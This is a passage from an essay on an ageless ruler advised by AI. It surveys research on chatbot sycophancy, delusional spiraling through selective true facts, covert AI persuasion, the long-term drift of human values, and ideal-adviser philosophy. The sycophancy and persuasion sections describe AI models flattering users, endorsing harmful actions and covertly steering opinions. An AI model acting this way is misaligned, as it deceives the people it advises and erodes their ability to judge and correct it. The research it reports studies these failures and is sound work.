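Larionov went further than the official in Prendergast's model, who only slants a report. He used up the region's future meat supply to make his report come true for one year. Much of the meat existed, so an inspector who weighed the deliveries could have confirmed a large part of the figure. Khrushchev needed to know how many breeding cows were left, but officials who hoped for medals had no reason to tell him.

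Herd cites this case, and he is probably right that a good AI system with access to the farms' records would have spotted the problem within weeks. But better forecasts help only a ruler who is willing to hear them, and Khrushchev laughed at the economists who gave him a more sober forecast.

### How much today's chatbots flatter

Chatbots can learn to flatter even though, unlike Larionov, they have no career or family to protect. Developers commonly train them by collecting people's ratings of their replies and adjusting the model to produce more of the replies that people rate highly. People often rate agreement highly, so the training rewards a chatbot for agreeing, much as pay rewards the worker in Prendergast's model.

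Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

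The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions that users described, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Developers have since replaced most of those models, but the newer ones still flatter. *FIGS* (2026), a test from September, scored models over several rounds of conversation, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a "factual" one. The table gives the share of conversations in which each of three tested models flattered the user.

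| Model | Ordinary prompt | Factual prompt | Most severe flattery, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 7% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 3% | 3% |

Under the ordinary prompt, every model's most common failure was giving in to pressure from the user. The factual prompt greatly reduced flattery, but it also made the models worse at validating users who deserved it. Gemini's failure rate on that measure rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Claude's from 1.8% to 12.8%. An AI adviser ordered to be blunt might therefore also stop supporting a ruler when she was right.

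It is unclear whether better models will flatter less. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other two under the ordinary prompt. But Vladimir Gubailovsky's TechInsider article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (title translated) describes a Stanford study that tracked the known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had faded, after 16 months on average, but three had grown worse, including flattery.

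### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

In the live chats, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than people who talked to the critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered.

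Participants also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often called it objective, fair or honest. Flattery's effect on their judgment of the dispute did not detectably change when the tone was warmer or colder, or when they were told that the reply came from a person instead of an AI.

The flattering replies may have had these effects partly because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. For a ruler, this may be the most worrying detail, because an adviser could help the prime minister forget the people in the fishing towns without saying anything false, simply by never mentioning them.

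However, the experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Much of the difference may therefore have come from criticism making people humbler, while flattery had little effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* partly supports this reading. In that study, AI argued for or against participants' political views or talked to them about something else. Arguing against their views made people less confident for up to 21 days, but arguing in favour did not make them more confident.

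Agreement may do little to strengthen people's political views, since they may already have heard most of the arguments for them, but someone unsure about a new quarrel is easier to sway. Even if flattery doesn't raise the prime minister's opinion of herself, surrounding herself with flatterers would deprive her of the criticism that would have lowered it.

### How a rational person can talk herself into a false belief

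The studies of flattery so far cover single conversations. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled how a conversation develops over time as each side responds to the other, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases.

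The simulated user is better at reasoning than any real person. She applies Bayes's rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives, and never makes a mistake in doing so. Suppose she is the prime minister, wondering whether a hostile country is paying the people who petition for an election. In fact, it isn't. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, in proportion to how strongly she believes it. If she thinks foreign funding 80% likely, she voices that suspicion in four rounds out of five.
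2. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot replies. With a probability that Chandra and colleagues call π, it flatters her, which means choosing the claim that will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
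4. She revises her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and a new round begins.

A fact that points to foreign funding has a 60% chance of turning up if the funding is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, so each message that reports one multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, four of these messages take her to 84% and eight take her to 96%. After twelve, the odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of a suspicion that is false. A message that points the other way divides the odds by 1.5, so in a mixed conversation she reaches that level when the messages for the suspicion outnumber those against it by twelve.

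Flattery makes this more likely because it creates a feedback loop. At 50%, she voices each opinion about equally often, so the chatbot's flattery pushes her in both directions. At 84%, she mostly voices the suspicion, so the flattery mostly strengthens it.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of flattering replies from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often even when only one reply in ten was flattery, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made random false claims, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the user less often than one that flattered at the same rate.

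They cite an estimate from a benchmark called SycEval that leading models flatter in 50 to 70% of replies, and they treat it as a rough guide. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that the benchmark changes the timing and strength of the user's objections at the same time, which makes its results hard to interpret. The simulations don't depend on the estimate, since they cover every level of flattery.

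### Why truthful chatbots and warnings help only partly

In the simulations, fewer users became convinced of the false belief when the chatbot could not say anything false, but some did anyway, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to report.

In the model, when the prime minister voices her suspicion, the chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting her. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so she hears true evidence for a false belief in almost two rounds out of three, while assuming that the chatbot picked each fact at random. With ten facts to choose from, the chance would be more than 99%. A superintelligent adviser with access to every bank record and telephone call in the country would almost always find evidence for her suspicion, such as a petition organiser with a cousin abroad.

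Requiring accuracy still seems to help a great deal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could both raise and lower belief, and participants trusted AI more when it had promoted the theory. Telling it to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote false theories. This may be because there is little good, true evidence for those theories, whereas a ruler's suspicions about real people would often have some true facts in their favour.

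Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how the chatbot flatters but not how often. She estimates its honesty as the conversation goes on. She did much better than the trusting user. If at least six replies in ten were flattery, she tended to notice and grew sceptical. At lower rates, she correctly concluded that some replies were informative but couldn't tell which, and she still ended up deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot.

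Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result from economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without more evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, then orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works and reasons correctly that each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60.

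Combining the two remedies did not solve the problem either. A flatterer that told only the truth was more dangerous to a warned user than one that also made things up, probably because selective truth leaves fewer signs of flattery.

Real people may do worse than the simulated user. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they carried on. Warnings about persuasion have also had little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI led people towards the truth by trying to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Participants who knew that it would try to do this changed their minds by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than participants without the warning.

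In the model, the user has only one source of information, so it overstates the risk to a ruler who also talks to independent critics. But several AI advisers would not necessarily be independent of each other. If they were copies of one system, or had all learned from the same person's approval, they would tend to flatter her in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### From false beliefs to changed values

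Suppose the prime minister wrongly becomes certain that foreign money is behind the petitions and bans them. Her values may not have drifted, because at 55 she would also have wanted to stop a foreign plot, and she might lift the ban if someone showed her the truth.

False beliefs can still change a ruler's values if they go uncorrected for long enough. By the time she learns the truth about the organisers, she may have jailed them and spent twenty years despising them. To admit her mistake, she would have to accept that she had locked up innocent people, so she has a strong motive to find another reason they deserved it. She may also have drawn a general lesson, such as that people who ask for elections are enemies of the country, and kept believing it long after she forgot the evidence. Learning the truth about the organisers would then no longer change her mind about elections.

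This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a ruler or over decades. Short-term evidence is fairly encouraging, since Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the false beliefs that AI had created. But their participants had not hurt anyone by acting on those beliefs, and they were corrected soon afterwards, while a ruler whose adviser flatters her might never be corrected.

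### Whether a superintelligent adviser would flatter

Herd agrees that current AI flatters a great deal, but he doesn't expect the problem to last. An AI that can plan and invent at a superhuman level must be very good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so he thinks it would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery. Herd expects she would remember asking, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice it. He also doubts that someone with the drive to seize control would deliberately blind herself.

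This is a good reason to think such an AI would know the truth, but a poor reason to think it would tell her. Larionov knew where his meat came from and concealed it. An AI could likewise know that a policy was failing and leave this out of its report if its training had rewarded it for pleasing her.

She also need not ask for flattery explicitly. Suppose engineers regularly offer her two versions of her adviser, and she keeps the one that seems wiser and fairer. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that she will often keep the one that agrees with her. After fifty such choices, she might have a thorough flatterer and believe she had picked the better adviser every time.

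cousin_it expects rulers to demand flattery openly, because they have always wanted yes-men. As evidence, he cites a 2026 dispute in which, as he describes it, the US government demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. The actual demand was narrower. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

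The two sides disagreed about which tasks Claude would perform, not about flattery. The dispute is decent evidence that governments want obedient AI, but weak evidence that they want AI that agrees with them, because a general can obey every lawful order and still tell the minister that the plan will fail.

Herd concedes much of cousin_it's point in a footnote. He writes that leaders tend to acquire flatterers, that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that the same tendency will lead rulers to tell their AI to flatter them. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that an honest AI adviser will help rulers grow wiser over the centuries.

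Herd is right that flattery isn't inevitable, since changing the prompt greatly reduced it in the *FIGS* tests. But a ruler could reverse such an instruction just as easily. At 55 the prime minister might order her AI to contradict her whenever she is wrong, and even use it to examine her own moral views. If she grew tired of hearing about the election at 80 and told it to drop the subject, an obedient AI would follow that order too.

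### An adviser that steers the ruler

An adviser could also push a ruler towards opinions she never held. A perfectly obedient AI would not do this against her wishes, but an engineer or a foreign spy might have tampered with it, or its training might have given it leanings nobody intended. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with AI shifted people's opinions even when the AI wasn't instructed to persuade them.

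AI that argues openly is already very persuasive in experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's ability to change people's minds with that of professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the human experts chose the topic, prepared in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. Its main advantage seems to have been supplying more information faster. When it had to write at human speed and length, debaters with extra coaching matched it.

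There is much less evidence of this power outside experiments. Linch (*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, 2026) judges that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one US campaign sent voters messages from AI chatbots, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli's explanation is that study volunteers have agreed to pay attention, while voters can ignore a message. The prime minister would be more like the volunteers, because she would consult her adviser every day and probably trust it.

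*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ruler's situation. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

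Whether a shift of one point every eight weeks matters over 300 years depends on how much of the change lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, with 40% left after one month and about 16% after two, secret argument could never move the prime minister by more than about 1.2 points in total. But if the 40% that remains after the first month is permanent, every eight weeks would add 0.4 points, which would total 100 points in under 40 years. Nobody has followed participants long enough to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

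Open argument would work much faster, but the prime minister would notice it and could order the AI to stop. A hostile adviser might do better by not arguing at all. The prime minister's AI could decide which petitions, reports and critics reached her, while the chatbot in the eight-week experiment had no control over what else people read or whom they met.

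## How values change over a very long life

Even if nobody steered the prime minister and power had no effect on her, her values would probably change over 300 years, because ordinary people's values change over 20. Psychologists have measured how fast this happens, but their longest studies cover only one lifetime. Depending on how one extrapolates their figures, at age 355 she could still have most of what set her values apart from other people's at 55, or almost none of it.

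### Four causes of change

Forethought lists four things that typically change people's values: their bodily condition (such as hunger), ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. A cure for ageing would remove only some of these causes.

Ageing changes people partly through the body and partly through the stages of life. Medicine might keep a prime minister's memory from failing, but she would still see her children grow up and leave. If doctors also returned her brain and hormones to their state at 25, some of a 25-year-old's priorities might come back too, though nobody has been able to test this.

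Disapproval would do very little harm to a ruler who can ignore everybody. But by the time she was 355, almost everyone around her would have grown up in a world unlike the one she remembered, and she might absorb their assumptions without noticing. Many of them would also copy her, so she might change them more than they changed her.

New information would change her values more the longer she lived. She would hear three centuries of news, discoveries and arguments, and her younger self would accept some of the resulting changes as learning.

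Forethought's list leaves out forgetting, which may matter little over 20 years but a lot over 300. The prime minister's loyalty to the fishing towns rests partly on her memories of people there. If she forgot them, the loyalty could fade without anyone giving her a reason to drop it.

### Rank and absolute change

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public underestimates how much personality changes. But *Personality over time*, a 2021 post on the psychology blog Replication Index, argues that people greatly underestimate how stable it is. Both can be right because they measure different things.

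Replication Index is discussing retest correlations, which most long studies report. Researchers give the same people the same questionnaire years apart and calculate how well the earlier scores predict the later ones. A correlation of 1 means everybody kept their place relative to everybody else, and 0 means the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. W. W. Norton's *Personality Development* describes three children who score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness and, as young adults, score 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is 1 even though all three have changed a lot.

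So a high correlation would not show that a ruler's values had stayed the same. If everyone who lived for centuries grew colder at the same rate, the prime minister could remain one of the kindest of them and still treat her subjects in ways that would have horrified her at 55.

Wright and colleagues measured absolute change by combining eight surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and estimating how average personality differs between the ages of 15 and 90. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness to new experience by 0.54 and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) by 0.40. Conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. They also asked 887 Americans, who rated these five traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly all of 20 other things, such as health and income. In the surveys, though, the traits changed about as much as life satisfaction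 and self-esteem.

Some people moved against these average trends. Ageing bodies and retirement probably cause some of the change, and the prime minister would experience neither.

### How well values last over decades

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. Over 6.7 years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood and 0.64 at age 30, and it levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70. The prime minister took power at 55, when a person's ranking on a trait relative to others is about as stable as it becomes. Her maladaptive traits may be less stable than the rest, since a later meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), found that such traits were less stable than adaptive ones.

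Part of what looks like change is measurement error, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Replication Index removes the error by assuming that

retest correlation = a × s^t

The correlation between two tests taken t years apart can be modeled as a × s^t, where a is the reliability of the questionnaire and s is the true stability of the values over one year. The psychologist Lowell Kelly tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again 20 years later. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over 20. Dividing the second by the first cancels a and leaves s^19 = 0.8, so s is about 0.988 per year, or 0.89 per decade. Kelly's measure of how much people valued others' welfare was much less stable, at 0.67 per decade. The other four kinds of value were between 0.80 and 0.85.

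More recent studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, which includes security, benevolence and power. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The average correlation between surveys was 0.53 when they were one to three years apart and 0.44 over the full 12 years. People's values can hardly have changed that much in a year or two and then barely changed in the next ten, so most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is probably measurement error. If we treat the short gaps as two years, the fall from 0.53 to 0.44 implies a true stability of about 0.83 per decade, close to most of Kelly's figures.

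The importance people attached to power had the lowest 12-year correlation of any value, at 0.38. The questions about power were probably less reliable, since it also had the lowest average correlation over the short gaps. The 12-year figure is therefore weak evidence that a ruler chosen for her lack of interest in power would be especially likely to develop one.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. On average, they came to care slightly more about other people and the environment, slightly less about success and power, and noticeably more about order and tradition. However, steady trends like these explained only about 3 to 5.5% of the variation in their answers, while differences between one person's answers in different years accounted for more than 40%.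 Some of that 40% was measurement error, but the result suggests that a person's values mostly fluctuate and seldom move in one direction for long.

According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, no other known research had followed adults' values over a comparable part of their lives. Researchers know much more about personality traits than about values, and what a ruler wants for her subjects depends on both.

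### From one decade to three centuries

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 per decade. This implies slightly more stability than Kelly found in any value, so the assumption favours the prime minister staying as she was.

If drift compounds, each decade multiplies the correlation by 0.9. It falls to 0.9^10, or 0.35, after a century and to 0.04 after three centuries.

But some differences between people may never change, because of lasting causes such as genes. Suppose these account for 60% of the variation between people and that only the other 40% drifts. The correlation after n decades is then

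0.6 + 0.4 × c^n

where c is how well the changeable part lasts from one decade to the next. To give 0.9 after one decade, c must be 0.75. The correlation then falls to 0.62 after a century and never drops below 0.6.

The table also gives the resulting chance that a ruler who started out kinder than 84% of people is still kinder than the average person her age. This assumes that kindness follows a bell curve.

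| Years | Correlation if drift compounds | Chance she is still kinder than average | Correlation if 60% is permanent | Chance she is still kinder than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 98% | 0.90 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.69 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.62 | 79% |
| 300 | 0.04 | 52% | 0.60 | 77% |

If drift compounds, the prime minister at 355 would resemble herself at 55 hardly more than a stranger would. In effect, the country would have slowly changed rulers without anyone choosing the new one. If 60% is permanent, she would probably still be kinder than average, but there would be almost a one in four chance that she was not. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. At 0.67 per decade, the figure for Kelly's measure of concern for others, compounding drift would reduce the correlation to 0.02 within the first century.

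Existing data can't fully settle whether personality stability keeps falling over time or levels off. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) fitted two curves to a set of personality correlations that averaged about 0.65. One curve fell towards zero and the other levelled off near 0.55, and both fitted the data. A single retest correlation can't distinguish between them, so researchers need to test the same people at least three times.

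The blog Replication Index describes a study that tested people at the start of college, at the end of college and at 40. After correction for measurement error, the correlation was 0.68 across college and 0.62 from then until 40. If the changes had simply compounded, the correlation for the whole period would have been 0.68 × 0.62, or 0.42, but it was 0.55, which suggests that something lasting pulled people back towards where they began. Schimmack, who writes the blog, had earlier modelled this with Anusic. Their paper, *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (2016), separated the variation that lasts from the variation that fades, and put the lasting share at more than half for personality. The estimate for the oldest people was 80%, but Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) faults that figure because it would mean that people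 change no more in 20 years than in 10.

The longest study gives less support to the idea that a large share of personality is permanent. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of children with ratings made 63 years later by the same people and by others who knew them. The estimated stability was 0.26 for steadiness of mood and 0.22 for conscientiousness. For self-confidence, perseverance, originality and the desire to excel, the estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. But teachers and elderly people may judge character differently, and 14-year-olds have much more change ahead of them than a 55-year-old prime minister does.

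On the whole, the evidence favours a lasting component in adults, but nobody knows whether it would last for 300 years. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019) notes that very few studies cover even 50. Some of what looks permanent over a normal lifetime may be an effect of upbringing that would wear off by age 200. Genetic effects would not wear off, but a ruler with advanced medicine might be able to edit her own genes.

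An ageless ruler might also be unusually stable. In Fraley and Roberts's model, people choose and shape their surroundings, which then reinforce the traits behind those choices. A sociable person, for example, makes friends, and having friends keeps her sociable. A ruler who can shape a whole country to suit her might therefore have fewer experiences that would change her than anyone else alive.

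### Whether a ruler would see it coming

A ruler who expected her values to change could prepare for it, but people may not expect it. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described the "end of history illusion". They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. People of every age reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the next one. This was true of values, personality and tastes.

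The comparison relies on people's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Their predictions may also be sensible. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said that they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change in either trait. On average, openness does stay roughly constant at that age. Someone who knows that she will change, but not in which direction, may also do best to predict no change.

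Still, the survey by Wright and colleagues did not ask people to remember anything about themselves, and its participants also thought of personality as unusually fixed. At 55 the prime minister would probably underestimate how much she could change by 85, and she would have no examples to help her imagine herself at 355.

### Hanson's doubt about unchanging immortals

The economist Robin Hanson has criticised the philosopher William MacAskill for describing immortals whose values never change. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that immortality might slow innovation and growth, but he thinks "mere immortality" is far from enough to keep values stable.

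His readers offered reasons on both sides. One thought that immortals would "rot" and described how the television series *Foundation* avoids this. Its emperor is always replaced by younger clones of himself, with one in training, a middle-aged one ruling and an elderly one giving advice. If this is the best way to keep a ruler's values the same, it depends on no single ruler lasting very long.

Another reader expected that an immortal's values would change through thinking, even without decay. Someone who believes that murder is wrong but that killing in war is right will notice the tension if she thinks for long enough, and will then either give up one belief or find a principle that explains both. An immortal ruler might change a great deal in her first century and then settle down once her views were consistent. Her younger self might endorse most of those changes.

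Forethought is more optimistic about stability, at least for whole societies. It suggests that the world's values might stabilise by default if people stopped dying, all major technologies already existed and AI could reliably pursue any goal. This conflicts with Hanson's view less than it seems to. Immortality would end the change that comes from one generation replacing another, but each person's values could still change. In a country with one permanent ruler, the changes that matter most are in the ruler's own values, so Hanson's doubt applies to the prime minister more directly than Forethought's argument does.

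### The Makropulos case

Philosophers writing about very long lives have mainly asked whether they would be worth living. The best-known discussion is a 1973 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir of life has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and indifferent, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

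Williams did not think she was just unlucky in her temperament. Some desires assume that a person will be alive anyway, such as wanting dinner when hungry. Others, which he called categorical desires, give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to raise a child or finish a book. Williams argued that if her character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that can mean much to someone with that character. If it changes enough to give her new categorical desires, it is unclear why she should have wanted that future, since it serves none of her earlier aims.

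Either outcome would matter to a ruler's subjects, though Williams was not writing about rulers. A bored prime minister might neglect her country, or start a war because it was something new. One who avoided boredom by changing might end up like the prime minister at 250, who is absorbed in astronomy and no longer cares about the fishing towns.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures don't run out. People can enjoy music, good meals and friendship again and again if they leave some time in between. He also pointed out that people's characters change during ordinary lives, and that this doesn't usually stop them from wanting to live on. New interests can still be a person's own if she comes to them gradually and for reasons she accepts.

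Fischer's reply makes an endless life look more bearable, but it is less reassuring when applied to rulers. Being obeyed and admired may also be repeatable pleasures, and a ruler could enjoy them for centuries without growing bored or having a reason to step down. Helping people might be a repeatable pleasure too, and if a ruler found it to be one, her long life would not threaten her subjects.

### Whether the promises of a 55-year-old bind a 355-year-old

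Parfit's fullest account of the theory behind his story of the young Russian socialist is in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a desire. Two days in a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these connections as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. By this measure, the prime minister at 355 is strongly connected to herself the day before, but she may have hardly any direct connections to the woman who took power.

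Lewis imagined a case like this, using the biblical Methuselah, who lived to 969. He arbitrarily supposed that mental connections last no more than 137 years. On that figure, the prime minister at 192 would no longer be the same person as the woman who took power at 55.

Parfit thought that little depends on whether we call the two the same person, and that what matters is how strongly they are connected, which is a matter of degree. He would say that once we know what the ruler at 355 remembers, wants and intends, there is no further fact to discover. The data on personality bear on this only indirectly, because someone could keep the same temperament and forget her whole early life. But if 60% of what distinguishes people is permanent, Beck's reply to Parfit keeps much of its force, since the later self would still have many of the earlier one's traits. If drift compounds for 300 years,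 very little would remain to support that reply.

Suppose citizens remind the prime minister that she promised an election within ten years, and she answers that a different self made the promise three centuries ago. Parfit's view partly supports her, since he thought weaker connections between earlier and later selves could weaken a commitment. But the same argument would weaken her claim to rule, because parliament gave the AI systems to the woman of 55. If the woman of 355 is a different person, she holds power only as an heir, and people who inherit an estate usually have to pay its debts out of it. So she would owe the country an election whether or not she is the same person.

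She owes the election because she promised it to other people, but she does not have to keep everything else she believed at 55. Her support for long prison sentences was only an opinion, and she was free to change it when she read the studies. The people who receive a promise can normally release the person who made it, but in this case they are all dead. Their descendants could perhaps release her instead, but she would have to let them vote to find out whether they wanted to.

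## Whether AI-assisted reflection could correct a ruler's values

A ruler who suspected her values had drifted could ask her AI to help her examine them. Herd expects rulers to do this over decades or centuries, with an honest adviser that knows far more than they do. This could work well for correcting factual mistakes, but it is much less dependable for correcting values, because there is no neutral way to decide which of a person's conflicting values she should keep.

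### The procedure and where it can fail

The proposal has four steps, which the ruler can repeat as often as she likes:

1. She states what she values.
2. The AI looks for conflicts among those values and for relevant facts she doesn't know.
3. The AI gives her the best arguments against her opinions.
4. She revises her values.

Suppose the prime minister says at age 120 that she believes in democracy and in keeping her people safe. The AI points out that her promised election is 55 years late. It shows her evidence that a vote would be peaceful and explains why her subjects want one. She thinks about it for a month and sets a date for the election.

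Each step could also go wrong. The ruler may not know what she values. She might list democracy because she has always thought of herself as a democrat, even though she would be furious if she lost an election. In the experiments described earlier, people in powerful positions tended to see their power as a service to others, so a ruler would probably describe her own values too favorably.

At the second step, the AI has to choose what to mention, because anyone's opinions contain many small conflicts. Raising the late election will push the ruler in one direction, while raising her failure to stop every riot will push her in another. A flattering AI can pick the conflicts and facts that suit her.

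The third step depends on good arguments being more persuasive than bad ones. A superintelligent AI might be able to argue convincingly for almost anything. If so, the fact that an argument convinced her would be weak evidence that it was sound.

The last step is the hardest to fix. Suppose the prime minister realises she believes both that people should choose their government and that nobody else is fit to govern. She could become consistent by holding the election or by deciding she no longer believes in democracy. The AI can't tell her which belief to give up without relying on another value, either hers or its own.

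### Ideal advisers in philosophy

Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what it means for something to be good. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and has no personal stake or special feelings about the people involved.

Other philosophers replaced this observer with a better-informed version of the person who needs advice. They wanted to improve on the simple theory that whatever a person desires is good for her. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it contains water, when it contains bleach. Asking what she would want if she knew all the facts handles this case but not others. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a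 fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know.

In 1986 the American philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his theory, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith later used a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do. He expected fully rational people to end up wanting the same things.

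Railton's formula defines what is good for the person who gets the advice, which limits how much it can help a ruler's subjects. The prime minister's informed self might correctly tell her that she would be happier if she never held the election. Firth's impartial observer would take the subjects into account, but a ruler would probably consult him only if she already cared about being fair to them.

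### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) turned the idea into a proposal for what a very advanced AI should do. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and then act on those wishes. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits this to wishes that most people would share after such a change. For example, nearly everyone might agree that the AI should not kill them, even if they still disagreed about much else.

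According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a method for choosing an AI's first goals with a description of a good place to live. Another problem is that people's values might not converge even after extended reflection.

A ruler who reflected alone with her AI would be using a version of this procedure that includes only one person, which removes a major protection. If only one person in a billion wanted to see prisoners suffer, Yudkowsky's AI would not act on that wish, because so few people share it. If that person were the ruler and the wish survived her reflection, her AI would carry it out. Her values would also develop without other people, so no one would argue with her as an equal.

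### Many possible advisers

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that theories based on a fully informed self are unworkable. One of his objections is that people change, so each person has many informed selves. An informed version of the prime minister at 55 might want an election, while an informed version of her at 355 might not. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for settling their disagreements.

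Sobel also doubted that one adviser could judge every life a person might lead. He thought that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. To avoid this problem, the adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and so many memories returning at once might drive the adviser mad. Finally, Sobel worried that such a perfect adviser might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

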